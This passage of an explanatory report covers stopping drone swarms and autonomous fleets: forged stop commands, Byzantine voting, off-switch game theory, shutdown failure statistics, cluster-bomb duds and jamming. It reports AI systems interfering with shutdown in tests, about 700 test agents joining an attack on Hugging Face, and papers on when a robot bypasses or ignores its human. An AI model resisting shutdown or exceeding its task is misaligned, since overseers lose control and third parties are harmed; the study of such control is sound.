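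Skymagic said that no drone crossed the show's safety boundary, and the festival's organisers said that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the planned exclusion zone. Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* quotes a harbour worker who disagreed. He said the drones looked "well and truly outside their flying zones" and that one fell within metres of people he was with. Another worker saw drones hit the marina wharf and nearly hit staff.

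These accounts may be compatible. At Melbourne the geofence lay well inside the exclusion zone, so a drone could leave its flying area and still come down in an area closed to the public. Workers may have been allowed there when spectators were not. It is also hard to judge where an invisible boundary lies from the ground at night.

Six drones landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*. LBC reported that a Skymagic spokesperson said all 89 came down in the water, but the ATSB describes its investigation as covering both water and ground collisions. The bureau recorded no injuries. At the end of May 2026, it was still collecting evidence, including video and flight data, and expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. It had not published a cause, so the radio interference explanation still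 comes only from the operator. City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* reported that the festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

### When hundreds of fallbacks start together

Melbourne lost 85 per cent of its drones and Sydney about 9 per cent, although both crews ordered a hold. In Sydney, if Skymagic's account is right, most of the drones could still fly normally, and hovering gave the crew time to think. In Melbourne the problem was the wind, and the hold order made the drones hover against it until they sank. A single fallback for lost links, bad weather and position errors will sometimes be the wrong one. An operator flying one drone may then lose that aircraft, but a fleet whose units all have the same settings and meet the same wind can lose most of its drones.

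Landing on the spot causes a different problem when only some drones do it. The Melbourne drones took off into ten layers of 50. If the layers were directly above one another, a drone landing from the top would pass through the positions of nine others. Strong wind on the night similarly made drones from the upper layers drop into lower ones and collide. Drones keep their spacing if they all descend together at the same speed, but fallbacks that respond to each drone's own errors do not start together.

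Drones returning together crowd the airspace near home. They could return in turn, but at one landing every two seconds, 500 drones need nearly 17 minutes and 1,000 need more than 33. A Newton can hover for about 26 minutes on a full battery, so the last few hundred of 1,000 would run out of power while waiting. Drones that took off together with similar batteries also reach their low-battery limits at about the same time, which could send them all home at once instead of in turn. Landing in batches on a wide grid is much faster, provided that each drone can still determine its position accurately enough to find its own place.

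Pilots may also hesitate to intervene because they foresee these collisions. The Orlando pilot carried on after losing control of 43 drones, and told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards.

A fallback for the whole group could have acted earlier in Melbourne. By the time the swarm started moving to the show area, the ground station had recorded 123 drones out of position, about a quarter of the total, but the software still sent the swarm over the harbour on schedule. A rule that cancelled the move when 5 per cent were out of position would have triggered within 15 seconds of the first take-off, while the drones were still above their launch grid. Some would probably have crashed on the wharf, because the wind there was already over the limit. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and now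 sends up a single drone first to measure the wind.

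## Units that ignore, forge or resist a stop command

Kill switches and fallbacks deal with machines that are broken or out of contact. They are less effective against an attacker who sends false stop commands or a machine whose software ignores real ones.

Operators want a stop command that one person can send quickly, because a runaway drone may cover 15 metres every second. But a command that is easier to send is usually also easier to forge, and a forger could ground a delivery fleet or make the drones in a light show fall on the audience. Requiring several people to approve each stop makes forgery harder but delays real stops.

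Suppose five people each hold a secret key. Each has an 80 per cent chance of answering within a minute, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any given key.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough people answer within a minute | Chance that the attacker can forge a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.001% |
| All five | 33% | 1 in 10 billion |

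On these invented figures, three approvals are a good compromise. Most of the benefit disappears if all five keys are on one office network, where a single break-in could expose them all.

The number of approvals can also depend on the harm a forged command would do. A forged landing order might result in the loss of a few drones, whereas a forged hard stop over a crowd could kill someone. One person could therefore be allowed to order a landing, while cutting the motors would require two. An order to restart also needs strong protection, because a forged one would undo a genuine stop. But waiting for a second approval can take too long. At Goodwood, Alauda's crew would have had only about two seconds to cut the power.

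### Proving that a command is genuine

The simplest protection against forged commands is a shared key, a secret number stored on the operator's computer and in every drone. The computer combines the key with the command to produce a short code, then sends the code with the command. Each drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if it gets the same code. But anyone who captures one drone and extracts the key can command the whole fleet.

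If each drone has its own key, capturing one exposes only that drone's key. But the operator must send a different code to every drone, which makes a broadcast stop command much longer.

A digital signature avoids both problems. The operator signs commands with a private key, and the drones check the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce signatures, so a forger cannot use it to fake a command.

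| Protection | What an attacker can do with one captured drone's keys | Extra data to stop 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Forge a stop for the whole fleet | 16 bytes |
| A separate key for each drone | Forge a stop for that drone only | 16,000 bytes |
| Digital signature | Forge no stop commands | 64 bytes |

The table assumes 16-byte codes and 64-byte signatures, which are common sizes. A 64-byte signature is long for a simple radio, and the Army laboratory's one-byte messages have no room for one.

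An attacker can also record a genuine stop command and send it again later, without knowing any key. To prevent this, the operator can number each command and sign the number along with it. A drone that has received command 57 then rejects any command numbered 57 or lower. This fails if the drone loses the number when it restarts. A drone that was out of range when the operator sent command 57 would also accept a recording of it the next day. An expiry time in the signed message solves that problem, provided the drone has a reliable clock. The clock may be unreliable if the drone sets it from satellite signals, because an attacker can fake those signals.

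Expiring permissions need the same protection. Otherwise an attacker could keep a runaway flying by replaying an old renewal.

An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that jammed or forged messages are a more serious concern for a largely autonomous swarm than for drones under human control. It proposes quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as quantum states so that the users can detect any interception. Engineers have sent such keys through open air mainly in experiments. The method would protect a key on its way to a drone, but someone who captured the drone could still read the key from its memory.

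### How many liars a vote can survive

A captured drone may also hold its own private key for signing reports. Other drones will accept those signatures, because a signature proves who sent a message, not whether it is true. The drone could report that it had stopped while it was still flying. Engineers call a unit that sends false or inconsistent messages Byzantine, whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

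Suppose ten drones have lost contact with their operator and vote on whether to land, and up to three of them may be Byzantine. If three votes are enough to land, the Byzantine drones can ground the swarm by themselves. If landing requires eight votes, they can block it by staying silent. Any threshold from four to seven votes prevents both.

A Byzantine drone can also send some neighbours a vote to land and others a vote to continue. With a threshold of four votes, part of the swarm might then land while the rest flew on. Requiring seven votes for either decision prevents this. Any two groups of seven drones out of ten share at least four members, at least one of which must be honest. An honest drone votes only one way, so the two decisions cannot both get seven votes.

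The same reasoning for n drones, of which f are Byzantine, gives the condition

n > 3f

so fewer than a third can be bad. A swarm of 1,000 can tolerate 333, but it then needs 667 matching votes to make a decision, which takes time to collect over short-range radios.

### Charging robots for their reports

A swarm can also reduce the influence of bad units gradually. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested this by giving small wheeled robots the floor-estimating task that Zakir and colleagues later reused. The bad robots usually reported that none of the floor was white.

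The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record of which each robot holds a copy. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can quietly change an old entry. A program stored in the record handled the estimates:

1. Every robot received the same allowance of digital tokens, at longer and longer intervals.
2. A robot had to pay tokens to submit an estimate.
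3. The program rejected estimates too far from the swarm's average and combined the rest.
4. Robots whose estimates it accepted earned tokens, while the others lost what they had paid.

Bad robots soon ran out of tokens and could no longer submit estimates. With nine bad robots out of 24 (37.5 per cent), the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been off by about nine points. The team repeated this setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. They also simulated swarms of up to 120 robots with a quarter of them bad.

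The 37.5 per cent is above the one-third limit, probably because these robots gave false reports about the floor but still maintained the shared record correctly. Robots that also attacked the record would be harder to handle. Honest robots can be penalised too, as in one long simulation where two of them submitted poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens afterwards.

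Investigators can also use the record. Every robot holds the same copy, so they need only one surviving robot to see which messages the others sent. A 600-minute run with 120 robots produced only about 74 megabytes of data.

Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter robots could get around their simple rules. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) shows one way to do this in a swarm that trains a shared model. Some bad robots first sent good contributions to earn tokens, which they could later use to manipulate the model. When there were three or more bad robots, they consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones.

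### Voting robots out

The voting system that Zakir and colleagues proposed in 2026 goes further, because a bad robot can lose its membership as well as its tokens. Robots present at the start can vote, and newcomers can vote after one or ten valid estimates, depending on the setting. A vote begins once at least half the swarm, and at least five robots, have requested one. Voting lasts for five blocks of the shared record, or at least 75 seconds. Expulsion takes at least five votes, and the robot must also appear on half of the lists of suspects. The robots that voted against it share its tokens.

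The team tested the system in three simulated experiments, each starting with 12 robots. In one, four were bad from the start, and for every robot expelled, three newcomers arrived, each with a 50% chance of being bad. When the bad robots kept their reports just close enough to the average to avoid an older filter, the swarm's estimate stayed within five percentage points of the truth, but bad robots still made up about a third of the swarm.

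Another experiment started with 12 honest robots and added only bad ones. Bad robots peaked at 80 per cent of the swarm when newcomers needed ten valid estimates to vote, and at 100 per cent when they needed one. In the last 15 minutes, when no new bad robots arrived, their share fell below a third under the ten-estimate rule but stayed high under the one-estimate rule.

The one-estimate rule failed partly because only the original robots could add blocks to the shared record. As bad newcomers voted the original robots out, the record could stall, which also prevented further expulsions. Real robots behaved much like simulated ones, but the team ran only one physical test for each of four settings, starting with eight robots and later using up to about 24.

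The method for choosing suspects treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots also produce similar estimates as they approach the right answer. Zakir and colleagues note that this contributed to the wrongful removals. They suggest that each robot keep its detection method secret so that bad robots cannot learn to avoid it, but all the honest robots in the tests used the same method.

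Voting is also a slow way to stop a runaway drone. The simulated robots checked for suspects about every eight minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers more than a kilometre during the 75-second vote and about 7.5 kilometres between checks.

### Exclusion does not stop the motors

The other robots ignore an expelled robot's messages, so it can no longer influence them. This protects the swarm's task but does not necessarily stop the expelled robot. Neither blockchain study required the swarm to disable a robot that refused to stop.

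*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a paper from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, suggests that a more powerful "mother" drone could take control of a small one that behaves erratically and keep it away from a crowd. This would work only if the small drone accepted the mother's commands, and a hijacked one may not. The paper also mentions a proposal for machines with pre-programmed death, modelled on the way the body removes diseased cells. Like a kill switch or an expiring permission, this mechanism would have to be one that the malfunctioning software could not interfere with.

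Zakir and colleagues propose that people set the rules in advance and keep the power to pause the swarm, while robots handle routine votes, but they did not test this. The precaution is sensible because enough bad members could block a shutdown that needed the swarm's approval.

### Two fleets with weak protection

Security flaws in commercial robots can let the wrong person command a whole fleet. In 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in four models from the Chinese maker Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. An attacker within short radio range could take complete control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The flaw was still present in the robots' software on 20 September 2025. *CVE-2025-35027*, published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the same four models and rates the flaw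 as high severity, at 7.3 out of 10.

Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the takeover. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes flaws found later in one of the humanoids, the G1, that could also let an infection spread from robot to robot. The researcher who found them had tested this on only two robots in one room. Nobody knows how far an infection would travel through a warehouse with dozens of robots.

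In the second case, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, gained access to other people's robot vacuums by accident while trying to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI's servers accepted his login for about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (*A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*). The flaw gave access to live cameras and microphones and allowed remote control, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

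DroneXL (2026) attributes the failure to permissions, not encryption. DJI's system could identify Azdoufal but did not limit him to his own vacuum. Signed stop commands also need a permission check, because a valid signature from a customer should not stop anyone else's machine. DroneXL reported in mid-February that one vulnerability remained open. A few days later, Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) said DJI had reportedly fixed the problem.

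### The off-switch game

A machine can also resist a stop command without any attacker if its software chooses actions by how well they serve a goal. The machine usually cannot achieve its goal while it is off, so disabling the off switch may serve that goal even if nobody programmed the machine to protect itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or veto it. For example, the robot might give the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

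| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10, because the human allows it | 0, because the human vetoes it | 6 |

Waiting is worth four points more than acting, which is the average loss that the veto prevents (0.4 × 10). The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

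Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. If the human always judges correctly, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

### Confident robots and fallible humans

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by waiting.

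Human error can then reverse the result. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, at least 50 per cent, and let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice. With the same values of +10 and −10, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is therefore better only if

e < 1 − p

The human's error rate must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own. That limit is 40 per cent when the robot is 60 per cent confident that it is right, and 1 per cent when it is 99 per cent confident.

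A robot should sometimes ignore a person's stop command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that a robot very confident in a badly mistaken goal would ignore a competent adult too.

Designers cannot solve this by making robots as unsure as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017). The problem is worse in a fleet, where 1,000 drones that each ask one question every ten minutes leave the operator with 100 to answer every minute. A rushed operator makes more mistakes, which weakens the drones' reason to wait for an answer.

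*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the human judges imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper therefore warns against software that produces a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

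| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs version-1 code without asking and asks only about version-2 code. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both want the same result and neither reasons badly.

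If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, always deferring to the user would again be among the best policies. But limited communication can make the assistant defer less, and so can giving the user more information. This matters for drones because their sensors pick up much that never reaches the operator.

A noisy link can also give a robot reason not to consult its owner. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot that considers booking a hotel for its owner. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is so small, the robot does better not to ask if it would mishear the answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Neth also argues that some robots might not value the answer at all, for instance if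 designers make them especially cautious about misleading evidence.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about machines that give weight to human wishes. It argues that a shutdown request is evidence of those wishes, so the request should change what such a machine prefers. This effect offers no protection against a machine that gives human wishes little weight.

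These results all concern idealised machines. Neth points out that nothing in the design of current AI models obviously matches the decision rules in the game. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI systems sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down during a task, and others complied. The safer design for a physical machine is still a kill switch that its software cannot reach.

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

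The clearest recent case of a large autonomous group out of control involved programs, not devices. The AI company OpenAI was running about 1,200 software agents in a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

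The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and began to contain them the same day, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI took four days after the disclosure to establish that the agents were its own, even though it did not have to find them by radar or reach them by radio, as the operator of a drone swarm might.

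## Why a small failure rate leaves many units running

If a stop command fails on 1 per cent of machines, an operator with one drone will almost certainly stop it, but an operator with 10,000 will have about 100 still flying, and somebody has to find each of them.

Let N be the number of units and q the chance that any one of them fails to stop. The average number of survivors is

Nq

If the failures are independent, meaning that one unit's failure makes another's no more likely, the chance that no unit survives is

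(1 − q)^N

For 10,000 units and a shutdown failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance that every unit shuts down is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Normally between 80 and 120 units will keep running. To have a 95 per cent chance that none do, the operator needs a failure rate of about five in a million, roughly 2,000 times lower.

Only the second formula assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a bad software update disables every kill switch in the fleet in one shutdown out of 100, and the other 99 shutdowns work perfectly. The average is still 100 survivors per shutdown, but they all come from the one failed shutdown, which leaves all 10,000 machines running.

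How much a surviving machine matters depends on what it can do. A hundred small drones with 20 minutes of battery left are a short emergency, but even one drone that can recharge itself is a lasting problem, and one that can make copies of itself is worse.

### What testing can prove

A failure rate of five in a million is also very hard to demonstrate. Suppose engineers carry out n trial stops and every one works. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when nq is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about

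3/n

A hundred shutdown trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 3 per cent, which would leave 300 units running in a fleet of 10,000.

| Units in the fleet | Failure rate that gives a 95% chance of no survivors | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | about 580 |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | about 58,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | about 580,000 |

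At one trial a minute, day and night, the trials in the last row would take more than a year. They are equivalent to shutting down the whole fleet of 10,000 about 59 times in a row with no unit left running. A single failure would raise the required number of trials by more than half.

### Adding a second safeguard

The usual answer is to give each unit two ways to stop. If the two safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply, as they did for paired relays. A kill switch and an expiring permission that each fail on 1 per cent of drones would then leave an average of one drone in 10,000 running.

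Now suppose the two safeguards share a battery, which is dead in one drone out of 1,000. Each safeguard still fails on 1 per cent of drones overall, but 0.1 per cent comes from the battery and 0.9 per cent from separate faults. The chance that both fail is

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108%

or about 11 drones in 10,000. The battery causes only a tenth of each safeguard's failures, yet it causes nearly all the survivors. A third safeguard on the same battery hardly helps.

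| Safeguards on each drone | Average survivors in 10,000 if all faults are separate | Average survivors if a shared battery fails in 1 drone in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 11 |
| Three | 0.01 | 10 |

Separate safeguards also make testing easier, but only if their faults are independent. Two safeguards that each fail on 0.23 per cent of drones would then both fail on about five in a million, and showing 0.23 per cent takes only about 1,300 trials of each without a failure. Testing each safeguard alone cannot confirm that the faults are independent. To confirm it by testing, engineers have to run both in the same drone and look for cases where both fail, which again takes a huge number of trials. In practice, they have to examine the design for shared parts.

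### Mines that run out of battery

Landmines and cluster bombs provide the best field evidence on these calculations. They are small and cheap, armies scatter them by the thousand, and some contain devices meant to destroy or disable them if nobody sets them off.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), which is Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets two design limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 could therefore survive the first 30 days, but no more than ten should still work after 120 days.

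The second limit depends on a backup called self-deactivation, which the protocol defines as the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs, such as a battery. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, the backup must disable at least 99 per cent of those that remain.

A battery can plausibly do that because it runs down without anything having to work. A mine needs a working timer and detonator to destroy itself, but a fault in either one doesn't normally stop the battery from going flat. A mine with a flat battery still contains explosive, though, so a clearance team has to treat it as live.

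Mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless they are inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and civilians cannot enter. For scattered anti-vehicle mines the protocol gives no percentages and asks for such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". It also let countries put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years. (A 1907 rule on drifting sea mines already rested on a similar idea.)

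The protocol does not prescribe a test for either limit. Showing that mines meet the second limit would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, as for the rocket cut-offs, and each mine would have to be left in place for 120 days.

### The M85 and its shared parts

The M85 has a backup that depends much more on the main mechanism. It is a bomblet made by Israel Military Industries (IMI), and an artillery shell typically carries 49 of them. It weighs 292 grams, almost the same as a Perdix drone. It should explode when it hits the ground, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct device should detonate it a few seconds later. If both fail, the bomblet is a dud, the equivalent of a machine that survives shutdown.

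King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, describe how it works:

1. The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and its spin throws the bomblets outwards.
2. A ribbon unfurls from each bomblet. The drag unscrews the striker, which until then has locked a slide in place.
3. The spin moves the slide across, which brings the detonator under the striker. The bomblet is now armed, and the movement also lights a slow-burning fuse.
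4. On impact, the striker hits the detonator and the bomblet explodes.
5. If it does not explode, the slow fuse should set off the same detonator 15 seconds after lighting, which is normally five to seven seconds after impact.

Both ways of exploding need the first three steps and the same detonator. If the ribbon tears off, or a knock from another bomblet jams the slide, the bomblet never arms, so the backup can't set it off.

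In tests in 2006, the Norwegian army fired 9,408 M85 bomblets at a gravel range where sensors recorded each explosion. The main mechanism failed on 130 of them. Of those, 95 had never armed, so the backup self-destruct could work on only 35. It detonated 26 and failed on nine, which left 104 duds in total.

The backup therefore worked about 74 per cent of the time when it had the chance. If it had been independent of the main mechanism, it would have reduced 130 duds to about 34, but it reduced the failure rate only from 1.38 to 1.11 per cent. Thirty-five is a small sample, but earlier Norwegian tests also found that the backup worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time. In the manufacturer's own trials it had worked 97 per cent of the time, according to a British defence ministry letter quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*.

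### What the maker and its customers claimed

Manufacturers and armies commonly said that less than 1 per cent of M85 bomblets failed. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74 per cent. Human Rights Watch records that this figure came from acceptance tests in which 22 of 2,940 bomblets failed. The tests did not quite prove a rate below 1 per cent, because a batch of that size would do this well about one time in ten even if the true rate were exactly 1 per cent.

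In April 2003 a British minister gave Parliament a more cautious "proven maximum" failure rate of 2 per cent for the army's bomblet shell (Hansard, 2003). Two years later, 197 of 8,575 British bomblets, or 2.3 per cent, failed in a test in Norway.

IMI also quoted a much lower "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which counts only duds that had armed. Other tests found higher rates even on that definition. Six of the 22 British failures had armed, which is 0.2 per cent of the batch, and the nine in Norway come to 0.1 per cent.

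The definition is also a poor guide to danger. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers, one at a time, for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling or transport. Eighteen exploded, although the researchers had expected none to.

### What clearance teams found in Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 and did not publish how many. To estimate the failure rate, King and colleagues had to count the duds and the shells. A clearance team searched each site by eye and with detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers worked out the number of shells from empty casings, impact craters and the base parts that fall off when a shell opens, then multiplied by 49, the number of M85s in each shell. Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure.

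| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | about 10% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | about 12% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | about 12% |

In total, 42 of the 392 bomblets were duds. The researchers left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because they wanted to measure only the bomblets. At Bafliyah this excluded another 43 duds. People living nearby would have had to deal with those too, so the figures understate what the attack left behind.

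On the other hand, the method could inflate the average failure rate, because the researchers chose from places where somebody had already reported unexploded bomblets and so missed any strike that left none. But this cannot explain a measured rate of about 10 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent, because the chance of 19 or more duds among 196 bomblets would then be far below one in a billion.

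A more serious possibility is that the team undercounted the shells, since residents or soldiers might have carried casings away. But about 39 shells must have landed at the first site for the failure rate there to be 1 per cent, and the team found signs of three or four. At another site, which had not been fully searched, a clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent and expected a fuller search to find more duds.

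King and colleagues show that the failure rate in some places was about ten times what the users had claimed. Their evidence comes from eight shells at three sites, too few to give an average for the whole country, and they do not offer one. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, campaigns against cluster bombs. However, one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the study gives the counts and maps for each site.

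Weaker evidence from Iraq also suggests a higher failure rate. British forces fired 102,802 M85s there in 2003. A failure rate of 0.74 per cent would have left about 760 duds, but a bomb-disposal expert who worked in the area remembered two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total.

### Why the tests gave better results

Test ranges differ from battlefields in several ways that affect the M85:

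- **Ground.** The Norwegian range is flat, hard gravel, which suits a mechanism that needs a sharp impact. Mud, snow or thick plants soften the landing, and branches can catch the ribbon and leave the bomblet hanging.
- **Spin.** A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets as they leave it. In Norway, 0.92 per cent failed with the weaker charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one. Israel has guns that can use a still stronger charge, though nobody outside its army knows which one it used.
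- **Weather.** The Norwegians stopped testing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise interfered with the microphones that recorded explosions.
- **People.** Crews on a range have time to check their settings, while tired crews under fire make more mistakes.

These differences do not fully explain a tenfold gap. King and colleagues describe the conditions in Lebanon as favourable, with mostly hard ground, professional crews under little fire, and well-kept ammunition.

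In the Norwegian test, fewer than one dud in ten had armed, but in Lebanon about half had. Armed duds therefore made up roughly 5 per cent of all the bomblets at the Lebanese sites, compared with 0.1 per cent in Norway. If the backup still worked about three times in four, the main mechanism must have failed on about a fifth of all bomblets after they armed. That seems a high failure rate for stony ground. Weak detonators or slow fuses are a more likely cause, since a bad detonator disables both mechanisms. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than those in the Norwegian test. King and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much, but they note that slow-burning fuses age faster than other parts.

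The hard gravel test range gave the main mechanism its best conditions, so the tests hardly exercised the backup. Engineers could make the same mistake with drones by testing the lost-link fallback only where the normal radio works well. The 10 per cent figure doesn't apply to drones, because they aren't fired from a gun.

### How the maker and the armies responded

After the Lebanon study came out, Ynetnews reported that IMI still claimed a dud rate below 1 per cent. Israel's defence ministry decided to stop buying American cluster bombs and equip its artillery with a local self-destructing type instead, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel turns to cluster bombs which self defuse*. The switch could still have been an improvement, since King and colleagues found that M85s failed much less often than the older American bomblets in Lebanon, though they could not tell how much of this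 was due to the self-destruct device.

Britain at first kept the M85. Its defence ministry said the weapon had been highly effective against Iraqi armour and had helped save the lives of British troops, according to DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008). Within weeks the government was preparing to accept a treaty banning most cluster bombs, and a Foreign Office source said this would mean giving up the M85, Common Dreams (2008) reported. Britain signed that December. After buying IMI in 2018, Elbit Systems said it would stop making cluster munitions, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*.

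The United States did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2008 it set its own rule that, from the end of 2018, its forces would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It abandoned the rule in November 2017 (Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*).

Even a weapon that met the 1 per cent limit in combat would leave many duds. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon in 2006, and a 1 per cent failure rate would have left 40,000 duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) compares two versions of the same American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10 per cent of the warheads and bomblets failed, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds and 500 bomblet missiles would leave 47,500.

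The organisation reissued the study because Lithuania had left the cluster-bomb treaty and other European countries were considering it, partly on the argument that newer self-destruct devices had solved the problem. The US Army is also returning to these weapons. The Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* reports that in December 2025 the Army looked for American companies able to make 30,000 new XM1208 cluster shells a year. Common Dreams, relaying The Intercept, says the shell has more complex fuses, self-destruct features and a target of less than 1 per cent duds. Testing 299 bomblets without a failure would be enough to support that claim with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the ground, weather and firing charge used in the test.

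## Stopping devices from outside: jamming, cut-off services and force

If a machine does not respond to its stop command and its fallbacks fail, people without access to its software can still withhold something it needs or physically disable it. Cutting off a shared service can affect thousands of machines at once, but each then does whatever its designers programmed it to do when the service is lost. Force also works on machines that need nothing from outside, though most weapons engage one target at a time.

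### Five services a machine may depend on

| Service | What the machine usually does without it | What weakens the method |
|---|---|---|
| Control radio | Starts its lost-link fallback or continues on a preset route | Onboard decisions, or a fibre-optic cable in place of the radio |
| Satellite navigation | Drifts, lands or leaves the steering to the pilot | Cameras and motion sensors that work out its position |
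| Mobile or satellite internet | The same as without control radio | A second network, or other machines that relay messages |
| The maker's servers | Stops if the servers plan its work, and otherwise continues | Software that runs entirely on the machine |
| Charging | Runs until the battery is empty | Solar panels or another charger |

Cutting off the first two usually means jamming, which works if the jammer's noise is strong enough at the drone to drown out the real signal. Both signals travel one way, so over open ground each weakens with the square of the distance. The jammer's strength relative to the operator's, measured at the drone, is

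J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power that the jammer and the operator send towards the drone, and d_J and d_S are their distances from it. If both transmit with equal power, and the drone is two kilometres from its operator but 500 metres from the jammer, the noise is 16 times stronger than the command.

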